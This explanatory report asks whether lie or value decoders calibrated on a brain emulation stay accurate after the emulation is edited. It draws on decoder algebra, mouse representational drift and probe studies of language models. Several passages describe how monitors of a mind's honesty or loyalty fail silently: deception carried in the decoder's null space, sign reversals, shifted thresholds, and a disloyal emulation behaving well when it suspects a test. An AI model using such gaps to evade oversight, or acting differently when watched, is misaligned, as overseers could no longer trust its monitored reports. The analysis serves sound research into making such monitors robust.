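# Whether neural decoders trained on an original mind still work after edits

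## Neural decoders, brain emulations and edits

A neural decoder is a rule that turns recorded neural activity into an estimate of, for example, an intended movement, the value someone places on an option, or whether a statement is a lie. Researchers calibrate each decoder on one particular brain. A brain emulation is a computer model that reproduces a particular brain closely enough to think and behave as that brain would. Nobody has yet built one of a human brain. If somebody does, the emulation's owners will be able to edit it by deliberately changing its connections, cell properties or structure. A decoder calibrated before an edit may or may not still be accurate afterwards.

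Suppose a laboratory emulates a woman's brain and trains a decoder to detect the emulation's lies. On test questions, the decoder catches most lies and rarely flags an honest answer. Engineers then edit the emulation's memory circuits to remove the memory of a car accident. The next day they question the emulation about the accident and many other topics, and the decoder labels every answer "honest". The engineers can't tell from these labels alone whether the decoder is right. It may be right even if the emulation falsely denies that the accident happened, because the emulation no longer remembers it and so isn't lying. But the emulation may be lying about something else, and the decoder may miss the lie because the edit changed the activity that accompanies lying.

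### The state of brain emulation in late 2026

*A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* (Schons, 2025) distinguishes simulation, which aims only to match outward behavior, from emulation, which recreates the internal architecture that generates the behavior. A chatbot that imitates someone's letters is a simulation of the writer, however accurate the imitation is. The guide's working definition of a faithful emulation requires a verified wiring diagram of all the neurons, a detailed electrical model of each one, a variety of cell types, interacting chemical signals, connections that grow and disappear, and a virtual body.

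No model comes close to meeting that standard. Models of the fruit fly are the furthest along. In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems showed a software copy of a fly's neurons controlling a simulated body that walked, turned and groomed its antennae. The copy has 139,255 neurons and roughly fifty million synapses, the junctions through which neurons signal to one another. According to Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026), the simulated fly cannot form a memory because the model has no rules for plasticity, the way connections change with experience. In September an international consortium published the wiring diagram, or connectome, of a male fly's entire central nervous system, which has 166,700 neurons. MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026) estimates that the reconstruction took the equivalent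 of 44 years of human labor.

Within days, people were posting videos of the new connectome apparently playing computer games. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, examined the demonstrations whose source code he could find and concluded that "we have not uploaded flies". Most of these demonstrations did not run a full loop from sensation to movement. A connectome gives the number of synapses between two neurons, but not the strength or speed of each synapse or the electrical properties of the cells, so modelers have to guess or fit these.

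Lifelike behavior is poor evidence that a brain emulation reproduces the original brain's activity. In *The digital sphinx*, Tuthill (2026), Bingni Brunton and two others joined the connectome of a nematode worm to a simulated fly body and trained an artificial network to translate the worm's motor signals into movements of the fly's legs. The hybrid walked very much like a fly. A decoder calibrated on a living fly would not work on this model because the model's internal activity doesn't correspond to any fly's.

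Much less has been done at human scale. In 2024 researchers at Fudan University simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,000 graphics processors, at 1/120 of natural speed, for about five minutes of biological time. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, points out that they extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan of one author's brain and gave each neuron an average of 600 synapses, five to ten times too few. More recently, Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) describes a predictive model that will learn from MRI and magnetic recordings of people as they watch, listen, remember and describe. The team plans to collect data for five years, and The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) notes open questions about the model's usefulness and feasibility. Even if it succeeded completely, the model would not be an emulation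 in Schons's sense, because it starts from coarse recordings of activity and not from a wiring diagram. Schons finds it plausible that a human brain will run on a computer within the next few decades.

Nobody has edited a human emulation and tested whether a decoder trained before the edit still works. Researchers have only indirect evidence, from animal brains whose activity changes over weeks, brain implants that need recalibration, animals whose preferences or memories an experimenter altered, and language models that developers retrained without updating the decoder. Any conclusion about emulations drawn from these cases is an inference.

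### Proposals to check emulations by reading their states

Shulman (2010) suggested inspecting an emulation's internals for loyalty before any of these models existed. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, he imagined groups of copied emulations whose members would accept deletion for the sake of shared aims. To get trustworthy copies, someone would start from a single saved emulation, because all its copies begin with the same motives, and examine some copies exhaustively through psychological tests, staged situations and "direct observation of their emulation software". Direct observation matters because a disloyal emulation with human-level intelligence could behave well whenever it suspected a test.

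Shulman does not explain how observing an emulation would show whether it is loyal. A neural decoder is the obvious candidate, and the neural activity it needs would be easy to access. An electrode array in living tissue usually picks up a thousand neurons at most, but Linssen and Koene (2025) observe in *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* that simulation software comes with interfaces for reading out the state of the whole system.

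Shulman worried that copies would come to hold different values as their experiences diverged. He proposed deleting each copy after a limited time and starting a fresh one from the saved state. The original check stays valid because the fresh copy is identical to the one the examiners tested. It doesn't cover an edited emulation, which nobody has examined. In the same paper, Shulman expected owners to alter emulations in ways that mimic drugs, neurosurgery and genetic changes, discard the many impaired or mentally ill results, and keep the few that work better. Competition could then force owners to adopt alterations that raise productivity but also increase the risk of insanity or changed values.

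One could apply each enhancement to a few copies first and have unenhanced copies test them before enhancing the rest. This helps only if the tests are good, and the unenhanced copies could have validated their tests only on the kinds of mind that existed before the enhancement.

This question is part of a larger argument over whether emulations would be a safer route to powerful AI than systems built from scratch. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Shulman, Salamon called emulations "a relatively known quantity" because they would begin with human values, but warned that "once you start editing, the brains can become inhuman fast". Confidence in this route has since weakened. Schons took up emulation mainly in the hope of making AI act in line with human values, but is now less sure that emulation will achieve this, given how quickly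 AI has developed without it. There is also doubt about whether emulations are a known quantity, because small chemical changes already alter people's moods, memories and judgment. An edit that made someone much cleverer would be a far larger intervention, and its effects might be harder to interpret than those of a change to an artificial network whose architecture its designers chose. A decoder that stayed accurate through edits would partly address this doubt.

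### How to build a decoder

To build the lie decoder, the laboratory records the firing rate of each neuron in the emulation while it answers, say, two thousand questions. The laboratory then labels each answer with the correct category, "lie" or "honest". Labelling is the hard part, because the laboratory knows which answers are lies only if it told the emulation when to lie, or asked about facts that it could check and that the emulation certainly knew. Lies told on instruction may also not look much like lies told to deceive.

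An algorithm then fits the weights. In a linear decoder, the simplest kind, each neuron has one weight. The decoder multiplies each firing rate by its weight and adds up the products to give a score, and the algorithm searches for weights that give lies high scores and honest answers low ones. The laboratory then sets a threshold, above which a score counts as a lie, and tests the decoder on held-out answers, which were not used in the fitting. This test is needed because, with enough neurons, an algorithm can always find weights that match chance patterns in the answers used for fitting. The held-out answers still come from the unedited mind, so a good result on them is a reason to trust the decoder on that mind, for questions of that sort.

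Researchers often summarize such a test by the AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the probability that a random positive example, here a lie, scores above a random negative one, here an honest answer. A perfect decoder has an AUC of 1, and chance is 0.5. The AUC does not depend on the threshold for flagging an answer. Judging the decoder at the threshold in use requires the operating point, which is the share of honest answers it wrongly flags and the share of lies it catches at that threshold.

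An edit can leave a decoder's AUC unchanged while making its old threshold miss most lies. In an invented example, honest answers score 0 on average and lies score 3, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The AUC is about 0.98, and a threshold of 2.33 flags 1 percent of honest answers and 75 percent of lies. An edit then lowers every score by 2. Lies still outscore honest answers just as often, so the AUC is still 0.98, but the old threshold now flags only 9 percent of lies. False alarms also almost disappear, which an operator might well mistake for an improvement.

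### Kinds of edit

The simplest edit is a change of overall gain, which might be used to imitate a drug crudely. Every neuron, or every neuron of some type, responds to the same things as before, but more strongly or more weakly, so the pattern of activity changes in size but not in shape.

An edit to individual connections is less uniform. Strengthening or cutting a synapse changes what the receiving neuron responds to, which in turn affects the neurons beyond it. The number of altered cells is a poor guide to the result. In the male fly, just under 5 percent of brain neurons are absent from females or take a different form in them, yet 12 percent of neurons show wiring differences. The MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology describes how these few cells reroute sensory information so that the two sexes respond differently to the same stimulus. These differences evolved, but an engineer could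 presumably make similar ones.

When engineers add or remove neurons, they change the decoder's list of inputs. A deleted neuron contributes nothing to the score, whatever weight it had. A neuron added after calibration has no weight, so it affects the score only by changing the activity of the old neurons.

Engineers would define a memory edit by its content (the accident) rather than by which parts of the emulation it changes. Physically, it would probably change many connections at once, since the usual hypothesis is that connections hold memories. Linssen and Koene infer from that hypothesis that synapses the software misses when it reconstructs a scanned brain could erase or distort memories, so such an error could have the same effect as a deliberate edit. Memory edits also matter to anyone running a lie decoder, because they change what the emulation believes and therefore which of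 its statements are lies.

An emulation with working plasticity would keep adjusting to its altered circuits after the edit, perhaps for weeks, so a decoder that passed a test on the day of the edit could fail a month later. Eon's fly could not show this effect because it does not learn. Even in unedited brains, neurons gradually change what they respond to while behavior stays the same.

### What an edit can do to a decoder's output

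Any of these edits can change the value the decoder is meant to estimate, the code for that value (the pattern of activity that carries it), or both. Suppose a decoder estimates how strongly an emulation prefers one option to another on a scale from 0 to 10, and that before the edit the true preference and the output were both 7. The figures below are invented.

| What the edit changed | True preference afterwards | Output of the old decoder |
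|---|---|---|
| Neither | 7 | 7 |
| The value | 3 | 3 |
| The code | 7 | 3 |
| Both | 3 | 7 |

If the decoder's output falls from 7 to 3, it may have correctly registered a new preference, or the preference may be intact and the decoder out of date. An unchanged 7 is just as ambiguous. The last row shows the worst case, in which changes to the value and the code happen to cancel. Changing both could produce any output, and some changes to the code don't affect the output. For the lie decoder, the "value" is whether the emulation is lying.

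A decoder fails silently when it gives wrong answers that look normal. A linear decoder can do this because it turns any list of firing rates into a score, even a list from a mind that its weights no longer fit, and many of those scores will fall in the usual range. Other failures are easier to notice. If the preference decoder began to give scores of 40 on its ten-point scale, someone would investigate.

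The direct way to find out whether the old decoder still works would be to test it on newly labelled data from the edited emulation. Labels are easy to get for a movement decoder, because the laboratory can ask for a movement and watch for it. For a lie decoder, the laboratory would need some other way to know when the edited emulation was lying. It could again ask the emulation to lie, but it would then be assuming that the edited emulation's unprompted lies still resemble the ones it tells on request.

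## How a change in neural activity alters a fixed decoder's output

A fixed decoder keeps the weights and threshold it had at calibration. If the decoder is linear, the effect of an edit depends heavily on the direction in which the edit moves neural activity. A small movement in one direction can do more damage than a huge movement in another. The same algebra applies whether the activity comes from an emulation, a mouse or a language model.

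### The score and the class separation

Write the recorded firing rates as a list x with one entry per neuron, and the weights as a list w of the same length. The decoder computes

score = w·x + b

where w·x is the sum of each firing rate times its weight, and b is a constant offset.

If an edit changes the activity from x to x + v, the score changes by w·v. Suppose two neurons have weights 0.8 and −0.6. If the first fires 4 spikes per second faster and the second 3 slower, the score rises by 3.2 + 1.8 = 5. If instead the first fires 3 faster and the second 4 faster, the score stays the same, because 2.4 − 2.4 = 0. Both changes have length 5 (the square root of the sum of squares). In a space with one axis per neuron, the weights define a direction called the readout direction, and only the component of a change along that direction affects the score.

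How well the score tells lies from honest answers depends on the gap between the two average scores and on how much scores vary around each average. Let Δ be the mean activity during lies minus the mean activity during honest answers. Let Σ be the covariance matrix, which holds the variance of each neuron's rate from answer to answer and the degree to which each pair of neurons varies together. The class separation, written d' and pronounced "d-prime", is

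d' = w·Δ / √(wᵀΣw)

The numerator is the gap between the average scores. The denominator is the standard deviation of the score within one class, on the assumption that both classes have the same Σ. If the scores are also normally distributed, d' determines the AUC:

AUC = Φ(d'/√2)

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The formula comes from subtracting the score of a random honest answer from the score of a random lie. Measured in standard deviations of a single score, the difference has mean d' and standard deviation √2, because the two variances add. The AUC is the probability that this difference is above zero, which is Φ(d'/√2).

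*When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (Hai and Li, 2026) proves that under these assumptions the best weights are proportional to Σ⁻¹Δ, and that no other classifier, linear or not, achieves a higher AUC. These weights favor neurons whose activity differs a lot between the classes and varies little within them. The weights depend on Δ and Σ in the unedited mind, so an edit that changes either one can make them a poor fit.

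### A worked example

Suppose the lie decoder gives honest answers an average score of 0 and lies an average of 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. Then d' is 2 and the AUC is 0.92. The laboratory sets the threshold at 2.33, so the decoder flags 1 percent of honest answers and catches 37 percent of lies. The table shows the results of several edits, with the decoder's weights and threshold unchanged. Honest answers keep their original scores under every edit except the uniform shift.

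| Effect of the edit | d' | AUC | Honest answers flagged | Lies caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, or movement in the null space | 2 | 0.92 | 1% | 37% |
| Uniform shift: every score falls by 1 | 2 | 0.92 | 0.04% | 9% |
| Rotation of the coding direction by 30° | 1.73 | 0.89 | 1% | 28% |
| Rotation of the coding direction by 71° | 0.65 | 0.68 | 1% | 5% |
| Loss of half the signal | 1 | 0.76 | 1% | 9% |
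| Sign reversal | −2 | 0.08 | 1% | under 0.001% |

### Null-space movement and uniform shifts

The null space of a linear decoder with weights w contains every change in activity v for which w·v = 0. With N neurons, this is a single condition on N numbers, so N − 1 independent directions of change have no effect on the score. In artificial networks, a decoder that reads internal activations is called a probe and is usually linear. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) uses the term "probe-visible quotient" for the part of a network's internal state that a given set of probes can detect. For linear decoders, the visible part has at most one dimension per decoder, so a thousand of them on an emulation with 86 billion neurons would leave nearly all directions of change unmonitored.

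Most changes in the null space are presumably harmless, because they leave the old signal where the decoder can detect it. But an edited emulation might represent a new kind of deception entirely in the null space, for instance on neurons that engineers added after calibration and that have no weight in the decoder. The decoder would then give such lies the same score as honest answers.

A uniform shift adds the same vector v to the activity for every answer, so every score changes by w·v. An edit that raises or lowers the resting activity of some neurons could do this. The order of the scores doesn't change, so neither does the AUC, but in the example, lowering every score by 1 cuts the share of lies caught from 37 to 9 percent. Raising every score by 1 would catch 75 percent of lies but also flag 9 percent of honest answers, and the operators would soon notice the extra false alarms.

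Varshney (2026), in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, tested this on artificial data with a known change. A uniform shift left the AUC the same to machine precision, but accuracy at the old threshold fell from 73.5 to 55 percent. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, found a similar effect in one update of a public language model, where detection fell from 74 to 37 percent with almost no change in AUC.

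A change of gain has a similar effect, even though it doesn't shift all scores equally. Suppose w·x averages 10 for honest answers and 12 for lies, and the offset b is −10, which gives the scores of 0 and 2 in the example. An edit then lowers every firing rate by 10 percent. Honest answers now average −1 and lies 0.8, with a standard deviation of 0.9. The separation is still 2 standard deviations and the AUC is still 0.92, but the decoder catches fewer than 5 percent of lies because its offset was right only for the old firing rates.

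### Rotation of the coding direction

The coding direction is the direction of Δ, the vector from average activity during honest answers to average activity during lies. An edit rotates this direction if, for example, some neurons that used to fire more during lies stop doing so and others start. The emulation still represents the difference between lying and honesty as clearly as before, and a decoder trained after the edit would work just as well as the original did. But the fixed decoder detects only the part of the difference that is still along its readout direction.

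We can calculate this amount from the formula for d' in a simple case. Suppose the noise is "round", meaning that the two classes form equal Gaussian clouds with the same standard deviation σ in every direction. The best weight vector w then points along Δ, and we can scale it to length 1.

1. Before the edit, w·Δ is the full length of Δ, written |Δ|. The standard deviation of the score is σ, so d' = |Δ|/σ.
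2. The edit rotates Δ by an angle θ without changing its length. The part along w is now |Δ| cos θ.
3. The noise is the same in every direction, so the standard deviation of the score is still σ.
4. The new separation is therefore d' = (|Δ|/σ) cos θ.

The fixed decoder keeps a fraction cos θ of its old separation. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, derives this rule for probes, and it also follows from formulas in vision science. Leroux, Leahy and colleagues (2024), in *Defining metrics of visual acuity from theoretical models of observers*, model a person reading an eye chart through imperfect optics. The person compares the blurred image with sharp remembered letters, which amounts to applying a fixed decoder to a changed signal. An ideal reader would know exactly what the blurred letters look like. Dividing the person's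 separation by the ideal reader's gives the cosine of the angle between the difference the person is looking for and the difference that is there.

The cosine falls slowly at first. A 30° rotation leaves 87 percent of the separation and lowers the AUC only from 0.92 to 0.89, but the share of lies caught at the old threshold falls by about a quarter, from 37 to 28 percent. At 71°, a third of the separation is left and the AUC is 0.68, and at 90° no separation is left. The 71° figure is from *Long-term unsupervised recalibration of cursor-based intracortical brain–computer interfaces* (Wilson, Stein and colleagues, 2025), which reports it as the median angle between decoders fitted one to two weeks apart to one man's brain implant. Decoders fitted within a single session differed by 41°.

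The cosine rule can fail badly when noise is larger in some directions than in others. Suppose activity varies in only two directions, with a standard deviation of 10 in the noisy one and 1 in the quiet one, and the average activity for lies differs from that for honest answers by 2 in each. The best decoder gives the quiet direction a hundred times as much weight as the noisy one, and its AUC is 0.92. Now rotate the difference by 45° without changing its length. If it turns toward the quiet direction, d' rises from 2 to 2.8 and the AUC rises to 0.98. If it turns toward the noisy direction, d' falls to 0.03 and the decoder does almost no better than chance. Under the cosine rule, d' would be 1.4 in both cases.

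The rule also covers noise of any shape if the axes are first stretched or squeezed until the noise is round. In those coordinates, the cosine of the angle between the weights and the new difference equals the fixed decoder's separation divided by the separation that the best possible linear decoder would now have. Imaging researchers call the square of this ratio "sampling efficiency", as in *Discrimination tasks in simulated low-dose CT noise*. To calculate it for an edited emulation, a laboratory would need new labels to measure the new difference between lies and honest answers.

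Other assumptions can fail too. An edit may change the amount of noise as well as the coding direction. The scores may not be normally distributed, in which case d' no longer determines the AUC. A decoder fitted to too few answers was not exactly aligned with the best direction even before the edit, so a rotation might bring the coding direction closer to its weights. Tsatsos found that probes on retrained language models often kept more of the separation than the cosine predicts. The angle between the old and new coding directions is therefore a weak basis for deciding whether a decoder still works.

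### Loss of signal and sign reversal

A decoder loses some or all of its signal when an edit makes the two classes' activity more similar or increases the noise along the readout direction. If an edit halves the difference between lies and honest answers, d' falls to 1, the AUC falls to 0.76, and the decoder catches only 9 percent of lies. If the difference stays the same and the noise doubles, d' and the AUC fall by the same amount, but the decoder catches 44 percent of lies and flags 12 percent of honest answers. Deleting neurons usually combines signal loss with a uniform shift in scores, because it removes each neuron's part of the difference between the classes along with its average contribution to every score.

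Halving the signal and lowering every score by 1 both leave the decoder catching 9 percent of lies, but adjusting the threshold fully repairs only the second problem. If every score has dropped by 1, the laboratory can lower the threshold by 1 to restore both the old detection rate and the old false-positive rate. If the signal has halved, a lower threshold catches more lies but also flags more honest answers. In Varshney's artificial data, refitting the threshold recovered 91 percent of the accuracy lost to a large shift, but only 17 to 37 percent of the accuracy lost to a weaker signal.

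A loss of signal is harder to tell from a rotation. Rotating the coding direction by 60° also lowers d' to 1, and when the noise is round, it produces the same scores as halving the signal. A new decoder trained on labelled answers from the edited mind can distinguish them. If the coding direction has rotated, the new decoder will reach the old AUC of 0.92, but if half the signal is gone, no decoder will do better than 0.76. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, retrained decoders this way and found that in fine-tuned language models the signal had usually survived but moved off the old readout direction.

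A sign reversal occurs when the coding direction rotates by more than 90°, which makes cos θ negative, so lies score lower than honest answers. An engineer could presumably cause one by making the excitatory synapses that carry the signal to the recorded neurons inhibitory. In a complete reversal, the average lie scores −2 and the AUC is 0.08. The decoder still separates the classes as well as before, so flipping the sign of its weights and resetting the threshold would fully restore its performance. Without labels, however, the laboratory cannot tell that this correction is needed. For a safety monitor, a reversal is much worse than a complete loss of signal because the decoder systematically rates lies as more honest than the truth.

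### Random and directed changes

If the readout direction w is scaled to length 1, a displacement of length r at an angle φ to w changes the score by r cos φ. A displacement straight along w changes the score by the full r, but one in a random direction usually changes it far less. With N neurons, the squared cosines between any displacement and N perpendicular axes add up to 1. A random displacement is equally likely to point in any direction, so its average squared cosine with w is 1/N, and the typical change in the score is about r/√N. With 10,000 neurons, that is 1 percent of r. Shire and Kim drew random directions in the 4,096-dimensional activation space of a language model and found an average absolute cosine of 0.012 with their probe. The formula gives a root-mean-square cosine of 0.016, which is always a little higher than the average absolute cosine.

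Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, prove the corresponding result for a classifier's decisions. To change a linear classifier's answer on any input, a displacement in a random direction has to be about √N times as long as the shortest displacement that would change it. In the worked example with 10,000 neurons, a displacement of length 1 directly against w cuts detection to 9 percent, and a random displacement would need a length of about 100 to move the scores as far.

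This protection is weaker than it sounds, because an edit that affects every neuron also produces a long displacement. If each firing rate changes by about δ, up or down at random, the displacement has length δ√N and the score typically moves by δ. If the edit changes each neuron's rate by as much as it ordinarily varies from one answer to the next, the score will typically move by about one standard deviation, as in the worked example. If changes of the same size all push the score in the same direction, and the decoder's weights are spread evenly over 10,000 neurons, the score moves by 100 standard deviations.

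Editing an emulation's motivation would change the circuits that carry value, which are the same circuits a value decoder reads. There is therefore no reason to expect the edit to be random with respect to the decoder's readout direction. Part of the resulting change in the decoder's output may correctly reflect the emulation's new values.

Even a loosely aimed edit could change the decoder's output. Fawzi and colleagues also consider a displacement in the most damaging direction within a random set of m dimensions. To change the output, it needs to be only √(N/m) times as long as the shortest displacement that would do so in any direction. If m is 1 percent of N, that factor is 10, however large N is. The theorem assumes a deliberate search for the worst direction. Engineers would not normally be trying to defeat the decoder, so the factor for an ordinary edit is probably between 10 and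 √N.

Some evidence suggests that real changes are not random in this sense. Shire and Kim found that fine-tuning a language model on safety data moved its activity more along the readout direction of a harm detector than general fine-tuning did. *Stable task information from an unstable neural population* (Rule, Loback and colleagues, 2020) analyzed natural drift in mice, which also overlapped the coding directions more than chance would predict.

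### Why a decoder can be confident and wrong

Many decoders report a probability along with the label. They usually use logistic regression, which treats the scaled score s as the logarithm of the odds and converts it to a probability with the formula p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). The decoder's confidence is the probability of the more likely label. In the worked example, if half of all answers are lies, the correct log-odds of a lie are twice the score, minus 2. An average lie, with a score of 2, gets an 88 percent probability of being a lie, and an average honest answer gets the same probability of being honest.

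These probabilities were accurate for the unedited mind. After an edit, the formula still converts scores the same way. Confidence rises with a score's distance from the point where both labels are equally likely, and an edit can move scores far to the wrong side of that point. After the sign reversal in the table, an average lie scores −2, and the decoder labels it honest with 99.8 percent confidence. Extra noise along the readout direction spreads the scores out, which can raise average confidence while lowering accuracy.

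In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to detect toxic comments from a language model's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each text, and then disturbed the embeddings without changing the classifier. The classifier's AUC fell from at least 0.85 to about 0.5, which is chance, but its average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73. Among its wrong answers, 72 percent had a confidence above 0.8.

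However, the disturbance was much larger than Sahoo and colleagues suggest. They equate a noise level of 0.02 with a turn of about 1°, but noise of 0.02 in each of 896 dimensions adds up to about 0.6 of the embedding's length, which would turn it by roughly 30°. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a classifier can stay confident when its performance collapses, but it does little to show that tiny changes cause such collapses.

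Looking at the scores of many answers together doesn't always help either. Suppose half the answers are lies and an edit swaps the two classes' scores, so that honest answers average 2 and lies average 0. The decoder now flags 37 percent of honest answers and 1 percent of lies. But the scores as a whole have exactly the same distribution as before the edit, so no statistic computed from that distribution, such as the average or the share above the threshold, would reveal the failure.

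## Drift in unedited brains and the decay of fixed decoders

Even without edits, the set of neurons that responds to a place, a choice or a smell changes over days and weeks in several parts of the mouse brain, while the animal behaves as before. Neuroscientists call this representational drift. It is the best-studied case of a neural code changing while what it represents apparently stays the same, and researchers have measured how quickly it makes a fixed decoder inaccurate.

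### Following the same neurons for weeks

To measure drift, an experimenter has to find the same cells every day. Most use calcium imaging. Calcium flows into a neuron when it fires, and a genetic modification makes the neurons produce a protein that glows more brightly as calcium rises. A microscope films the glow, and in some experiments it weighs only two grams and the mouse carries it on its head.

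Software then picks out the cells in each day's film by grouping pixels that brighten and dim together. Driscoll, Pettit and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic reorganization of neuronal activity patterns in parietal cortex*, matched cells that had similar positions and neighbors from one day to the next, then compared every match by eye. Mistaking a cell for its neighbor at this stage looks exactly like a change in the cell's response. The software can't identify a cell on a day when the cell stays silent. Peters, Hope and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinated Representational Drift Across the Mouse Cortex*, imaged more than 110,000 neurons in six mice but could match only about half of the cells between any two sessions.

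Electrodes record spikes directly, but the tissue can shift relative to them. Schoonover, Ohashi and colleagues (2020), in *Representational drift in primary olfactory cortex*, cemented a thin probe with 32 recording sites to each mouse's skull and waited at least five weeks for the tissue to settle. They recognized each neuron by the shape of its voltage spike. The median correlation between a neuron's spike shape on the first day and its shape on the last, 32 days later, was 0.97, compared with 0.31 between different neurons on a single day. They followed 379 neurons in six mice for the whole period.

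### Places, choices and smells

The hippocampus contains place cells, each of which fires mainly when the animal is in one part of its surroundings, the cell's place field. In a 2013 experiment, four mice ran back and forth on an 84-centimeter track in ten sessions over 45 days. About the same share of cells was active in each session, but only 2.8 percent were active in all ten. A cell with a place field in one session had about a 25 percent chance of having one five days later and about a 15 percent chance after 30 days.

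Cells that had a place field in two sessions nearly always had it in the same spot. A decoder trained on one day, using only cells with place fields on both days, could therefore still locate the mouse 30 days later, with a median error of roughly 7 to 13 centimeters. However, the researchers had to know where the mouse was on the later day to choose those cells, and someone relying on a fixed decoder would not know which of its inputs had dropped out.

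Driscoll and colleagues studied the posterior parietal cortex, which helps turn what an animal sees into movement. Five mice ran through a virtual T-shaped maze. The walls at the start were black or white, the next stretch looked the same on every trial, and at the end the mouse had to turn left or right according to the color it had seen. The mice did this almost perfectly for weeks. They seem to have needed this part of the brain for the task, since inhibiting it in a separate group of mice cut performance from about 85 percent correct to just above chance, although the inhibition may have spread to neighboring areas.

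Most neurons distinguished the two kinds of trial on fewer than half of the days, and only about 2 percent did so every day. A linear decoder trained on one day became less accurate as the interval grew but stayed above chance in tests up to 20 days later. Driscoll and colleagues attribute this to how individual neurons changed. Many gained or lost a preference for one kind of trial, but only 4.7 percent switched preference. A neuron that loses its preference stops helping the decoder, whereas one that switches pushes the decoder toward the wrong answer. The decoder's accuracy therefore fell toward chance, but the decoder never came close to reversing its answers. Decoders retrained each day stayed about equally accurate, so the population still carried the information, but in different cells.

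Responses drifted more in the piriform cortex, the main cortical area for smell. Schoonover and colleagues presented four or eight odors to each mouse, seven times each, every eight days. Only 2.8 percent of neurons had stable responses throughout. The strength of the responses on one day accounted for 52 percent of the variance in responses eight days later, but only 8 percent after 32 days. By then, a linear classifier trained on the first day performed close to chance. When the classifier used only the first 200 milliseconds after the first sniff, which some researchers think is enough to identify an odor, its accuracy fell from 74 to 33 percent, with chance at 25 percent. Here too, a classifier trained and tested on the same day did almost as well at the end of the experiment as at the beginning.

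### One decoder for many days

Rule and colleagues reanalyzed the parietal recordings to find out what it would take to keep a decoder accurate. They estimated continuous quantities (the mouse's position, speed and heading), which is harder than telling two kinds of trial apart. Of the neurons with strong location tuning, 60 percent had changed their preferred location within two weeks and 80 percent within 30 days. A linear decoder trained and tested on the same day had an average position error of 47 centimeters in a maze 4.5 meters long, compared with about 1.5 meters for guessing. The error grew steadily as the time between training and testing increased.

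Building a decoder from the most dependable cells would probably not make it last much longer. In every mouse, no more than 1 percent of cells were consistently among the most useful tenth, and a cell that had been reliable so far did not necessarily stay reliable.

A better approach was to fit a single set of weights to data from all the sessions together, which covered 7 to 15 days depending on the mouse. This decoder worked in all four animals, though significantly less well than a fresh decoder for each day. Driscoll and colleagues had suggested, roughly, that a decoder could keep working without any coordination in the drift, because with so many neurons, random changes mostly miss any one readout direction. Rule's group tested this idea by simulating drift of the same size in random directions. The multi-day decoder did much worse on the simulated data than on the real data, so real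 drift has some structure that helps a fixed decoder. In three of the mice, the simulation came closer to the data when drift was limited to 14 to 26 dimensions, about a fifth of the total. If activity keeps drifting in the same few directions, a decoder can be fitted to rely on the others.

Decoders are only partly protected from drift. Rule and colleagues measured how well drift aligned with other changes in activity, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect alignment. Alignment averaged 0.36 with the directions in which activity varied from trial to trial at the same place in the maze, which carry no information about position. It averaged only 0.15 with the directions that coded position, but that is still above the level of about 0.07 that random drift would rarely have exceeded. Most drift was therefore harmless to the decoder, but the rest accumulated, and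 Rule and colleagues conclude that it would eventually ruin any readout with fixed weights.

Fitting the multi-day decoder required labels, in this case the mouse's true position, from every day on which it was supposed to work. Its success shows that suitable weights existed, but not that anyone could have found them in advance. Schoonover and colleagues tested this in the smell cortex by training a classifier on several early days and applying it to later ones, and the extra days of training data didn't help. The two studies covered different brain areas and time spans, so the comparison is imperfect. Still, a laboratory that had trained one decoder on an emulation before and after ten edits would face much the same problem with the eleventh, because it would have no labels from after that edit.

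Regular small corrections worked much better. When Rule and colleagues let the weights change between sessions, a change of roughly 12 to 25 percent per session was enough to match the accuracy of fresh decoders. They also tried a simple learning rule in which the decoder estimates the mouse's position, compares the estimate with the true position, and adjusts each weight in proportion to the error and to that neuron's activity. With weight changes of about 10 percent a day, this did as well as the multi-day decoder. On the simulated random drift, the same accuracy would have required changes of 93 percent a day. The required change also shrinks with more neurons, and fell below 4 percent a day when the researchers pooled 1,238 cells from different mice. However, all of these corrections used the true position, and a lie decoder would have no comparable supply of fresh labels.

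### Could behavior or measurement explain drift?

Some scientists doubted that the codes themselves were changing. They suspected that the maze smelled or sounded different from one visit to the next, or that the mice ran at different speeds, as Live Science's *Memories aren't static in the brain* recounts. *Contribution of behavioural variability to representational drift* argues more broadly that changes in behaviour can look like drift, because arousal and running alter activity across much of the brain, including in cells unrelated to the stimulus. Its analysis found similar "drift" in hippocampal cells that had no reliable response to the images the mice were watching. In *Hippocampal place codes are gated by behavioral engagement*, Pettit, Yuan and Harvey (2022) found that the place code degraded badly when mice lost interest in a virtual navigation task, even though they kept moving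 through the same environment. A gradual loss of interest over several weeks could therefore look like drift.

Daniel Dombeck's laboratory tested the objection by putting mice on a treadmill in virtual reality, where the experimenters controlled the input to several senses and could make each visit almost the same as the last. Dombeck expected the codes to be much more stable. *Hippocampal representations drift in stable multisensory environments* (2025) reports that differences in the environment or in behavior had no detectable effect on the rate of drift. Of 391 place cells found on the first day, only 164, or 42 percent, had the same place fields on the fifth, according to a passage from the paper quoted in IFLScience's *Memories of places drift in the brain*.

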